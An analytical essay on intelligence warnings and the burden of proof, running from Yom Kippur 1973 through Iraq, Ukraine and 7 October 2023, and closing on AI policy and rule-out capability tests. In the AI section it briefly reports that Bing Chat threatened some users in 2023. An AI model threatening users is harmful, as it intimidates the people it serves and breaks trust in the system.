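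Elazar resigned and protested that the commission had not judged him and Dayan by the same criteria. He had a good case, because he had wanted the larger mobilisation on 6 October and Dayan the smaller one, yet he lost his post and Dayan was cleared. The commission's reasoning would let a minister adopt whatever response threshold his generals propose without being accountable for it. The commission said that whether ministers should resign was a political question outside its authority. Public pressure soon led Meir to resign, and her government fell.

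The remedies proposed after the war were mostly organisational. Shlaim listed six, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central unit for evaluation. Betts named an existing American counterpart for each one, yet American intelligence agencies had also failed to foresee the war. Their failure makes it hard to believe that such reforms would be enough, though it doesn't prove that they were useless to Israel, which had let military intelligence dominate its national estimates.

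### Why not always assume the worst

If experts will sometimes miss the exceptional case, a government could treat every doubtful sign as preparation for war. Handel came close to recommending this in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977). He thought that in case of doubt it was always safer to mobilise, even at very high cost, especially for a country as exposed as Israel, provided that the army did not relax during frequent mobilisations and had elaborate criteria for telling real alarms from false ones.

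Betts thought a standing rule of this kind would fail because it would be very expensive and could provoke the war it was meant to guard against. He thought it would also lose credibility, because an army that mobilises at every sign comes to treat mobilisation as routine.

The expense argument is weaker for Israel than for most countries, at least if an alert is short. Even twenty alerts at the reported cost of Blue-White would have come to $200 million, a small price if one of them had prevented a large part of the losses of 1973. But a full mobilisation would have cost far more, because it pulls reservists out of much of the economy, and a warning without a date might keep them away for months.

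Israel's history supports the argument about provocation. In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into Sinai and Israel mobilised. The strain of keeping so many reservists under arms added to the pressure on the government to strike, which it did on 5 June. In October 1973 some Israeli leaders feared that total mobilisation would cause a war the Arab governments did not intend.

Handel's second condition also undermines much of his case. An army with reliable criteria for recognising false alarms would not need a rule for cases of doubt, and an army without them would have to mobilise constantly. A worst-case rule also doesn't specify which disaster to assume. On the morning of 6 October, Meir faced two possible disasters, a surprise attack and the loss of American support. She had reason to order an air strike if she assumed the first, but reason not to if she assumed the second.

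Four years later, the same fear of surprise made some Israeli generals suspicious of a peace offer. Sadat flew to Jerusalem in November 1977 and addressed the Israeli parliament. At a General Staff meeting a few days after he arrived, the generals disagreed over whether the visit was a brilliant ruse or a genuine initiative. The chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, was sceptical, and reported an order to prepare the units that look after the war reserve stores. The head of military intelligence also wondered whether the visit was a ruse, while another general, Rafael Eitan, defended Sadat. The Israeli Defense Ministry's *Sadat visit in Israel* dates the meeting to 21 November, though Ynetnews' *Hours after Sadat visit, IDF generals questioned Egypt's intentions* puts it on the 22nd.

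Betts saw Israel's conduct that month as an overreaction to the lesson of 1973. Preparing the stores was a reasonable precaution, because it was inexpensive and discreet, and Sadat had already deceived Israel once. But basing policy on suspicion of Sadat would have been disastrous, since a false alarm about a peace offer can prevent peace. Gur had told a newspaper a few days before the visit that it might be a trick, and a government that followed a worst-case rule could have turned Sadat away. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979.

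### Defences that work without warning

If warning will often fail and a government cannot keep assuming the worst, it can try to make surprise less damaging. This was Betts's main remedy, developed in Betts (1981), in *Hedging Against Surprise Attack*, and more fully in *Surprise Attack*. He wanted planners to expect that leaders would respond late, and to build defences that could survive the delay. His main concern was western Europe, where NATO's plans depended on mobilising and reinforcing in time. Betts accepted that the United States would probably deter a Soviet attack, but he thought the danger serious enough to plan for deterrence failing. Because NATO could not afford more forces than it needed, it had to make sure it could use the ones it had.

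In the earlier example, a surprise attack caused a loss of 30 units and an attack on alerted forces caused a loss of 10, including 1 for the alert. The threshold for ordering an alert was 4.8%. Suppose that stronger forces at the border cut the loss from a surprise attack to 14. The avoidable loss from a miss falls from 20 to 4, and the threshold rises to 20%. The leader can now wait for better evidence and will order fewer needless alerts.

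A country has to pay for these defences every year, whether or not anyone attacks. If an attack comes once in 50 years and warning always fails, a defence that saves 16 units per attack is worth up to 0.32 units a year. If warning works half the time, the defence is worth roughly half as much. A small country may find even that too expensive, which is why Israel relied on reservists. Forces that stand ready to defend at short notice may also be able to attack at short notice, so they can frighten a neighbour permanently, while an alert would do so for only a week.

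In 1973, Israeli planners treated warning as a substitute for troops. *Golda Meir*, a sympathetic opinion article in The Algemeiner, reports that Meir had asked how much notice she would get of an Egyptian attack, and that intelligence officers had assured her that warning on that front would be operational as well as tactical. The thin line of troops along the canal made sense only if they were right. Betts would have advised asking what that line could do if they were wrong. Planners could have answered that question without predicting the war, and the answer might have persuaded Elazar to call up some reservists on 5 October.

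### Whether better warning could prevent surprise

Gat is even more pessimistic than Betts, and finds that in the twentieth century surprise succeeded every time a state attempted it. This finding leaves out attempts that attackers abandoned because the victim was alert, which histories seldom record. The Japanese attack on Midway in June 1942 also counts against the claim, unless it covers only attacks that begin a war.

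Midway is central to the best-known challenge to Betts. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), the Israeli scholar Ariel Levite argued that the United States had many scattered signs but no high-quality warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, whereas it had such a warning before Midway and acted on it. Codebreakers in Hawaii suspected that "AF" in Japanese signals meant Midway. To test this, the Midway garrison reported by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down, and the Japanese soon told their own forces that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent three aircraft carriers to lie in wait, and they sank all four carriers in the Japanese attacking force.

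If Levite is right, Betts mistook a shortage of good warning for a failure to respond to it, and governments should spend more on codebreakers and agents. Betts disputed this argument in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989). An obvious weakness of the comparison with Midway is that the United States was already at war by June 1942. Nimitz did not have to worry about provoking Japan, alarming the public or looking like the aggressor. The reasons for delay that Betts emphasised had mostly disappeared six months earlier. Midway shows that commanders will act on excellent intelligence when acting carries little political risk, but it is much weaker evidence of how a government at peace would respond.

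Levite's objection is still a useful correction, because "victims usually had warning" can mean that the files contained signs of an attack or that someone told the leader an attack was likely. Betts's claim is well supported in the first sense. In the second sense, Israel's leaders had no adequate warning from their own analysts until the last morning, and they then responded within hours.

Erik Dahl, an American scholar and former naval intelligence officer, also thought surprise was more preventable than Betts did. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared failures with successes, including foiled terrorist plots. He found that broad strategic warnings were common but rarely led to effective action. Prevention usually required precise, tactical intelligence about the attack and leaders receptive to it.

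By studying successes, Dahl avoided a weakness of research that looks only at disasters. But terrorist plots differ from invasions in ways that favour his conclusion. Police can arrest a few suspects without mobilising a country, and an arrest is unlikely to start a war. The response threshold is therefore much lower, and officials can more easily be receptive.

His findings also describe what leaders have required before acting, which may be more than they should require. If leaders respond only to specific intelligence, analysts ought to look for it, but leaders who wait for it are setting a standard of proof that most warnings of war will not meet. Marwan's message was as specific as any leader could hope for, and Meir was receptive, but it reached her ten hours before the attack, and her army needed two days to prepare.

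## Iraq, Ukraine and Israel: changing demands for proof since 2002

Leaders tend to change the standard of proof they demand after each mistake, accepting weaker evidence of a coming attack after a surprise and wanting stronger evidence after a needless alarm. American and British intelligence overstated the threat from Iraq in 2002, and some European governments were slower to believe the warnings about Ukraine twenty years later because they remembered that error. In October 2023 Israeli commanders had a few hours to decide what action a handful of ambiguous signs justified.

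### How one failure moves the threshold

Grabo described how an intelligence agency behaves after missing a major crisis. Committees re-examine the evidence, and fragments that analysts had set aside now look like clues. Officials who used to ignore the warning analyst come to visit. Senior officials receive reports once thought too weak to pass on, and analysts issue warnings on less evidence than they would normally need, though she expected this mood to be short-lived.

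Grabo's example is the mistaken alarm over Romania after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, when warning specialists, who usually complained that nobody listened, tried to calm their colleagues. But she also thought that if agencies had been as ready to believe warnings before August, they would have reached much firmer judgments about Czechoslovakia.

Some of the alarm was reasonable. The invasion had shown that Moscow would use force against an ally, and Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had publicly condemned it. An analyst who had put the risk to Romania at 2% before August could justifiably have raised it to 10% afterwards. But an invading army has to assemble first, and there was almost no sign of a build-up. If analysts were ten times as likely to see so little sign of one when no invasion was coming as when one was, odds of 1 to 9 (10%) fall to 1 to 90, or about 1%.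 The mistake was to raise the starting odds and then ignore the evidence that should have lowered them.

By contrast, Grabo noted that agencies become more reluctant to warn after a false alarm, especially if policymakers have criticised them for it.

The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, called this swing "accountability ping-pong". When critics attack the agencies for missing a danger, the agencies lower their warning threshold. That produces false alarms, other critics attack those, and the agencies raise the threshold again. Tetlock and Mellers cite the decade after 2001, when critics first accused American intelligence of failing to put the evidence together before the attacks of 11 September, and then of inferring too much from the evidence on Iraq.

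Their main objection is that moving the threshold does not make analysts better at telling danger from safety. In the earlier example of 1,000 weekly reviews, the loss was about 130 units under the stricter alert rule and 218 under the looser one. An agency that spent half its time under each would lose about 174, so it would do better to keep the stricter rule. Better evidence would help much more. If alarming evidence appeared in 80% of dangerous weeks instead of 60%, and in 3% of harmless weeks instead of 5%, the stricter rule would produce fewer misses and fewer false alarms, and the loss would fall to about 70.

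To get that improvement, Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to score their forecasts and use the scores to decide which ways of choosing and training analysts work. They also want rival camps to agree in advance on tests that could change their minds. They admit that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are now or how much better they could become. An agency under attack from both sides has a good reason not to find out, because a clear record would give its critics more to criticize.

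They also mention that partisans habitually ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. The same official may therefore hold the two kinds of claim to different standards of proof without noticing.

### Iraq: what the analysts required

In a national estimate in October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. Most agencies also thought Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. An American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. After the invasion, searchers found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

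President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, to find out what had gone wrong with the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, said that analysts had "shifted the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq did *not* have WMD".

The shift began when the agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. In November 1990 they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned it had been much closer to one than almost anyone had expected. Analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things, and its obstruction of inspectors through the 1990s strengthened that view. By 1997 they still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work. But they thought it would need five to seven years to produce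 the material for a bomb, and said they could not be certain whether that period had already begun.

Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and failed to account for stocks it had once declared, so the WMD Commission accepted that analysts could reasonably start from the hypothesis that it still had some. Over time, however, analysts came to presume that the hypothesis was true.

Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies decided they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes *could* work in centrifuges, and treated Iraq's statement that they were for rockets as a cover story. The agencies' rocket specialists said the tolerances were too fine for rockets, but at the time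 they did not know the tolerances of the Iraqi rocket in question or of comparable American ones.

Almost all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one source, a fabricator code-named Curveball. Images from 2001 contradicted him, but analysts attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception.

Between 2001 and 2002 the agencies more than doubled the number of images they collected of suspected weapons sites. The analysts did not know how large the increase was and took what they saw as new activity on the ground, though much of it may have seemed new only because the sites were photographed more often.

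The commissioners' phrase about the burden of proof is accurate, but it covers more than one error. Analysts put the burden on anyone who thought Iraq had disarmed, and they set the standard of proof very high. CIA nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Because they read contrary evidence as a sign of concealment, hardly anything short of such a source could count in Iraq's favour.

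Analysts' habit of assuming that Iraq could hide everything probably did the most damage. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out some 700 inspections before the war without finding any stockpiles. An analyst might start with an 80% probability that Iraq has hidden stocks, and think a round of inspections would find nothing 30% of the time if the stocks exist and 95% of the time if they do not. When the inspectors find nothing, his probability should fall to 56%, and a second, independent round that finds nothing should lower it to 29%. But if he assumes that Iraq can hide everything, he expects the inspectors to find nothing whether or not the stocks exist, so he will stay at 80% however long they search.

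The commissioners contrasted the analysts' approach with requiring "affirmative proof" of the weapons, but that would also have been a mistake. An analyst estimating a probability should not place the burden of proof on either side, because the evidence may support an estimate of 50%. A burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, so the leader should apply it when deciding how to act.

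The WMD Commission came close to this point when it distinguished the analysts' task from American policy, under which Iraq had to show that it had no banned weapons. A government can reasonably demand such proof from a state with Iraq's history before lifting sanctions. But Iraq's failure to provide it was weak evidence that it had the weapons. Saddam Hussein wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. He destroyed his stocks after the Gulf War but kept obstructing inspectors. The commissioners doubted that considering his politics would have changed the analysts' conclusion, but by ignoring his politics, the analysts ruled out the possibility that he was telling the truth.

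In Britain, a Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler compared the assessments given to ministers with the underlying reports, including those that the agencies had rejected. Its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, found that Iraq had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons fit for use, if it had any, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). The review also criticised "over-reliance" on questionable human sources, as the Arms Control Association reported.

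Butler's committee also attributed part of the error to "a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", a passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Blair unscathed despite 'flawed' intelligence*. It saw a risk that worst-case estimates would lose their caveats and become the prevailing wisdom. Inquiries in two countries thus found the pattern that Tetlock and Mellers later described, but neither could show that analysts would have judged Iraq correctly without the surprise of 1991.

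Caveats were also lost when the intelligence was presented to the public. According to PBS (2004), Butler judged that the British government's September 2002 dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence, but not beyond them. RFE/RL (2004) reported that he thought the dossier's language may have made the intelligence seem fuller and firmer than it was. He also thought the dossier should not have included its prominent claim that Iraq could deploy some of the weapons within 45 minutes.

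### Whether Iraq refutes the doctrine

Grabo held that a leader who waits for proof will get no warning. The governments that invaded Iraq did not wait for proof, and the danger they cited did not exist. Her doctrine might have led them to the same mistake.

Part of her advice was to distrust people who found a harmless explanation for each indication, and not to let them have the last word. On Iraq, such explanations were largely right. The tubes were for rockets, and the activity at ammunition depots that analysts had read as the movement of chemical weapons was unrelated to such weapons. Analysts at the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force, who dissented from parts of the estimate, came at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority.

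Adding up indications also misled the agencies, because the indications were not independent. According to one senior analyst, the chemical weapons specialists had been moving towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on *biological* weapons reversed that shift, because the specialists reasoned that a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other. His fabrications therefore raised confidence in both programmes.

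Her central claim still holds, because leaders need much less evidence for some responses than for others. In an invented example, sending inspectors causes a loss of 1 unit and averts a loss of 40 if Iraq has the weapons, while an invasion causes a further loss of 60 and averts a further 80. Inspections are then justified if the probability that Iraq has the weapons is above 2.5%, and an invasion if it is above 75%. At 80%, both are justified, but if one fruitless round of inspections lowers the probability to 56%, only inspections are. The analysts' refusal to lower their estimate would therefore have changed the decision on the invasion but not the one on inspections.

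The invasion was also irreversible, whereas continuing inspections would have left open the option of invading later. Keeping an army in the Gulf through the summer would have been expensive, and the threat of force had probably got the inspectors in. But Iraq was not about to attack anyone, so waiting carried little risk and offered a good chance of learning more. The one percent doctrine, under which officials treat a small chance as a certainty, removes this distinction between inspecting and invading.

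Some supporters of the war had reasons that did not depend on the weapons. After the Butler Review, Prime Minister Tony Blair told the House of Commons that he could not honestly call the removal of Saddam Hussein a mistake, PBS reported. A leader who thinks that way sees much less harm in a false alarm, because he expects to gain something even if there are no weapons. He therefore requires less proof before acting, and the public is entitled to know the reason.

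### Ukraine: the allies' doubts

From the autumn of 2021, the United States and Britain warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In early December, American officials told reporters about a Russian plan involving up to 175,000 troops. In January, the British government accused Russia of looking for a friendly leader to install in Kyiv. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion began, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack.

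Ikani counts the warning about Ukraine as a success, even though it did not stop Russia's invasion. American agencies described the coming attack in great detail, said that Putin would decide at the last minute, and persuaded their own government.

Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when Russia invaded, and had to travel home overland. Ikani attributes much of this disbelief to Iraq, and some to the Americans' surprise at the fall of Kabul months earlier. She quotes a French insider who said that American intelligence was "considered to be prone to political manipulation".

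The French had reasons besides Iraq to doubt that Russia would invade. They could see the Russian troops for themselves, but their intelligence services thought that conquering Ukraine would do Russia far too much harm and that Putin had other options, as France's chief of defence staff explained in March 2022. They were right about the harm. As in Zlotnick's example of the large country and its small neighbour, Russia would have massed troops for a bluff as well as for an invasion, so the build-up alone could not show which one Putin intended. Washington and London had secret intelligence about Russia's plan, but their allies could not independently check much of it.

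A simple calculation suggests how much weight the memory of Iraq deserved. Suppose a French analyst put the chance of invasion at 10%, then received American intelligence that, if sound, was 20 times as likely before an invasion as before a bluff. If he trusted it completely, his probability would rise to 69%. If he rated it only one-half reliable because of Iraq, the method from the Cuban exercise would reduce the likelihood ratio from 20 to about 4.5, and his probability would be 33%. That large discount is defensible, but a one-in-three chance of a major war in Europe would still have justified preparing for refugees, looking for other supplies of gas, and keeping the head of an intelligence service out of Kyiv.

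The evidence also differed in kind. In 2002 analysts based their figure for Iraq's chemical stocks largely on gaps in its accounts and its capacity to make more, whereas in early 2022 anyone could look at commercial satellite photographs of the Russian army.

European governments had dismissed similar warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The EU's consulate there reported Russian troop movements in January and February, and the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden had been warning their colleagues for months. Other officials thought the two ministers were hawks and discounted their warnings. Ikani mentions the cry-wolf effect, but also says that Italy, Germany, Greece and Cyprus resisted the warnings because of their strong ties to Russia, particularly in energy. Governments that would lose a great deal by believing a warning can find reasons to doubt it even without the precedent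 of Iraq.

Many American officials made a different mistake by expecting Kyiv to fall within days. A government that believes this will see little point in sending heavy weapons, because they cannot prevent much loss in a war that short. An ally can therefore be almost sure an attack is coming and still do too little about it. In 1973 Israel's leaders had made the opposite mistake by overestimating their own army.

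### What Kyiv stood to lose by raising the alarm

President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the warnings in public. In January 2022 he complained that talk of imminent war was spreading panic and hurting the economy. When press reports named 16 February as the likely date of the attack, he declared it a day of national unity, and the day passed without an invasion. Ukraine had also seen a large Russian build-up in the spring of 2021 that did not lead to an attack.

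He told The Washington Post that August that telling Ukrainians to prepare for war would have cost the country $7 billion a month from October 2021. He also thought that Russia would then have taken Ukraine in three days, because so many people would have left.

The figure is Zelensky's own, and nobody can check what would have happened. Taken at face value, it means a public alarm would have cost Ukraine roughly $30 billion by the time of the invasion. The World Bank and its partners later put the cost of recovery and reconstruction after the first three months of war at $349 billion. If an alarm would have averted a tenth of that sum, it was worth raising only if the probability of invasion was above about 86%. If it would have averted a third, the threshold was about 26%. Counting lives saved would lower both thresholds. But if Zelensky was right that an exodus would have crippled the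 defence, an alarm would have increased the losses, and even certainty of an attack would not have justified it.

This is a respectable argument against telling the public to expect war, but it applies much less to moving aircraft, storing ammunition or mining the roads out of Crimea, none of which requires a public warning. Ukrainian commanders did disperse many of their aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack, and in the last two days the government called up reservists and declared a state of emergency. In the south, though, Russian troops moved quickly out of Crimea and took the city of Kherson in about a week. After the interview, many Ukrainians criticised Zelensky for depriving families of the chance to leave or stock up on supplies.

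Kyiv's doubts were at least partly sincere. Ukrainian officials said in January that Russia had not yet formed the strike force it would need, and the force that invaded proved too small to conquer the country. Like the French, they inferred that Putin would not attempt something likely to fail. Grabo's five questions share this weakness. To judge whether the adversary's leaders would tolerate the risk, an analyst has to use the leaders' own estimate of it, which may be badly wrong.

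### Israel on the night before 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups broke out of the Gaza Strip, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli army published summaries of its own inquiries in February 2025.

The Israeli army had believed that Hamas did not want a full-scale war and that any ground attack would cross the border at no more than eight points. The attackers used more than 60 routes. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault more than a year before the attack and judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

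During the night, Hamas members in Gaza switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work on the Israeli network. Senior officers, including the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, discussed this and other signs by telephone before dawn. They asked for more information and planned to talk again in the morning. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, sent a small team south, but the commanders did not put the border units on full alert or send them substantial reinforcements. According to published accounts, they feared that visible movements would show Hamas how Israel had learned of its preparations, or lead to a clash through miscalculation. The attack began at about 6:30.

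Invented figures can show how they might have reached that decision. Suppose the chance of a major attack on any given night was 1 in 5,000, and that signs like these were 200 times as likely on the eve of an attack as on other nights. The probability of attack was then about 4%. If waking the border units did 1 point of harm and would avert 100 points in an attack, it was worthwhile at any probability above 1%. The order was therefore worth giving, even though it would be needless about 24 times in 25. Adding 5 points for the risk of exposing a secret source raises the threshold to 6%, which is above the probability of attack, and refusing looks sensible.

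But the main reason to have such a source is to act on what it reveals. Soldiers can wake up, dress and man their posts inside a base without showing Hamas very much. The commanders had good reasons not to send a column of tanks to the border, but those reasons applied only weakly to the smaller steps.

Earlier signs that no attack followed probably mattered too. Israeli security officials said in February 2024 that Hamas had activated such SIM cards before. An officer who remembered this was right to give the cards less weight, though not to disregard them. An army official who briefed reporters on the inquiries said that Hamas had come close to attacking three times before and had postponed each time. Some of the earlier activations may have accompanied those plans, though this is only a guess. If so, they were accurate signs of postponed attacks, like Oster's warnings in the winter of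 1939, and officers learned the wrong lesson from them.

The belief that Hamas was deterred did more harm. Like "the concept" of 1973, it gave officers a reason to prefer the harmless reading of each new sign. Grabo's complaint about "other explanations" was poor guidance on Iraq but describes this failure well. Nobody can tell from the explanations alone whether a case is like Iraq or like this one, but a commander can still ask how much he would lose by taking a small precaution while he finds out.

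### Grading the warnings

Ikani's typology helps separate these failures. She grades a warning on whether analysts understood the threat in time, whether the warning reached people who could act on it, and whether those people took it seriously. The possible grades for each are full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure.

One of her own cases shows why a single verdict would be misleading. She grades as a full success the work of American intelligence agencies in correctly identifying the Russian hackers who broke into the Democratic National Committee's computers in 2015. Passing on the warning was a significant failure, because it took more than a year to reach the party's leaders or senior White House officials. When an FBI agent telephoned the committee in September 2015, the operator transferred him to a general help desk. She grades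 the Obama administration's response as moderate.

Her scale can be extended to Iraq, Ukraine and Israel, though other people might well choose different grades.

| Case | Understanding the threat | Passing on the warning | Leaders' reception | What went wrong with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Washington | Complete failure | Significant failure | Full success, on paper | Leaders chose an irreversible response on an inflated probability |
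| Ukraine, Washington | Near success | Full success | Full success | Officials underrated what weapons for Ukraine could avert |
| Ukraine, Paris and Berlin | Significant failure | Near success | Significant failure | Governments wanted too much evidence for inexpensive precautions |
| Ukraine, Kyiv | Moderate | Near success | Moderate | The cost of a public alarm may have held back quieter steps |
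| Israel, 2023 | Significant failure | Significant failure | Significant failure | Commanders wanted too much evidence to wake the border units |

Washington's understanding of the threat to Ukraine rates only a near success here because so many officials misjudged how the war would go. The grades for passing on the warning are low because senior officials were not told. According to the WMD Commission, doubts about Curveball did not reach Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. In Israel, nobody woke the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, until the attack had begun.

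Iraq does not fit the scale well. Leaders received the warning, accepted it and acted on it, which earns the highest grade for reception, although they should have resisted it more. Ikani allows that leaders may rightly dismiss a warning on its substance, but all three cases she grades in detail involved real dangers. To cover false alarms, the scale would also need a criterion for whether the leaders' standard of proof suited the response they were considering.

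In 2003 France opposed the invasion of Iraq and argued for giving the inspectors more time, a sound objection to starting a war on uncertain evidence. In 2022 French officials were just as sceptical of the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, even though they could have responded at first with steps that were easy to reverse.

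## Who must prove what about a dangerous AI system

Arguments about artificial intelligence have revived the dispute over the burden of proof. People may misuse an AI model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT), or the model may act in ways its developer never intended. In either case, someone has to decide whether to restrict the model without yet knowing how much harm it would do.

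*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), part of a series commissioned by governments, draws on the work of more than 100 experts. It describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, according to a passage reproduced by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026).

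Acting too early on a warning about AI can be harder to undo than acting too early on a military one, because a law often stays in force after the reason for it has gone, whereas an army can stand down after a false alarm. But waiting can also be irreversible, because a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot recall the copies.

### How much evidence policy needs

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that science should inform AI policy, and that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. They called for testing, incident reporting, monitoring, and research on marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to the harm people could already do without it. In 2025 the same researchers and three others developed the argument in the journal *Science*, saying that policy should follow evidence and also speed up its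 production.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies to the 2024 article by arguing that a high bar for evidence can become a reason never to act. Its main premise is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that could be used against them in court. A clean record is also weak evidence against a new kind of accident. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

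They add that industries facing regulation have often asked for more research as a way to delay it, and they invite readers to try to distinguish a 2024 letter against a Californian AI bill from old statements about tobacco and climate change. This is their weakest argument. People ask for more evidence whether or not a danger is real, so similar wording does little to show whether this one is. Their complaint about conflicts of interest is better. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that it did not disclose.

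"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" is most persuasive when it separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. The paper accepts that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argues that it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule, because the reports would supply some of the missing evidence. It lists 15 such process measures, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

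The two sides are fairly close. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard for measures that are hard to reverse, while Casper and colleagues mostly propose less burdensome ones. Both positions are compatible with a separate response threshold for each measure. They disagree more about what to infer from a lack of evidence. If companies seldom look for a danger or publish what they find, the public record will look much the same whether or not the danger exists, so a lack of evidence in that record should not reassure anyone.

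They might also disagree about who should judge the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes one of the field's main research conferences for that role. But Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference.

California has tried something close to what both camps wanted. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, outlined a "trust but verify" approach, which the state followed in the law SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explain that the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. They call the law a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity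 to evaluate models.

In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton called it "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. They also reject the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a grave danger is no excuse for failing to guard against it. Instead of drastic restrictions, they recommend building resilience through defences that limit damage whatever its source, such as repairing software flaws faster. Betts recommended much the same remedy for surprise attack. Narayanan also signed both of Bommasani's articles, so these camps overlap.

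Their objection is strong against measures worth taking only if the probability falls within a narrow range. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article. Someone else could defend 0.1%, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is closer. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to act, and its decision implies an estimate.

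The objection is also weaker for particular capabilities than for catastrophe in general, because evaluators can test whether a model can break into a well-protected computer but not how likely AI is to end in disaster. Resilience measures such as better software repair may contain a cyberattack, but none would allow recovery from a harm that killed everyone.

### Rule-out tests

Some AI companies have reversed the burden of proof in their frontier safety policies, the rules that developers of the most capable models set for themselves. Under a rule-out test, the company applies safeguards unless it can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research group that evaluates models, counts twelve frontier safety policies and traces the first to September 2023.

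A test of this kind has four steps:

1. The developer defines a dangerous capability in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones.
2. Evaluators test the model, typically during training as well as before and after release.
3. They ask whether the results show that the model *lacks* the capability.
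4. If the results do not show this, the developer applies the safeguards that the capability would require, and keeps testing.

In a hypothetical example, Anthropic stressed that a model may lack a capability even when evaluators can't rule it out. Anyone who reads this finding about the evidence as a discovery of danger has misunderstood it.

In an invented example of the reversal's effect, developers test 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous capability. The tests detect the capability in 8 of those 20, are inconclusive for 11 and wrongly rule it out for 1. Among the 80 harmless models, the tests rule it out for 48, are inconclusive for 28 and wrongly detect it in 4.

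| Rule | Dangerous models with safeguards | Dangerous models without safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards only if tests show the capability | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Safeguards unless tests show its absence | 19 | 1 | 32 |

The second rule applies safeguards to 11 additional dangerous models and restricts 28 additional harmless ones. It is better if leaving a dangerous model without safeguards does more than about two and a half times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. The rules differ only in how they treat unclear results, so better tests would make the choice between them matter less.

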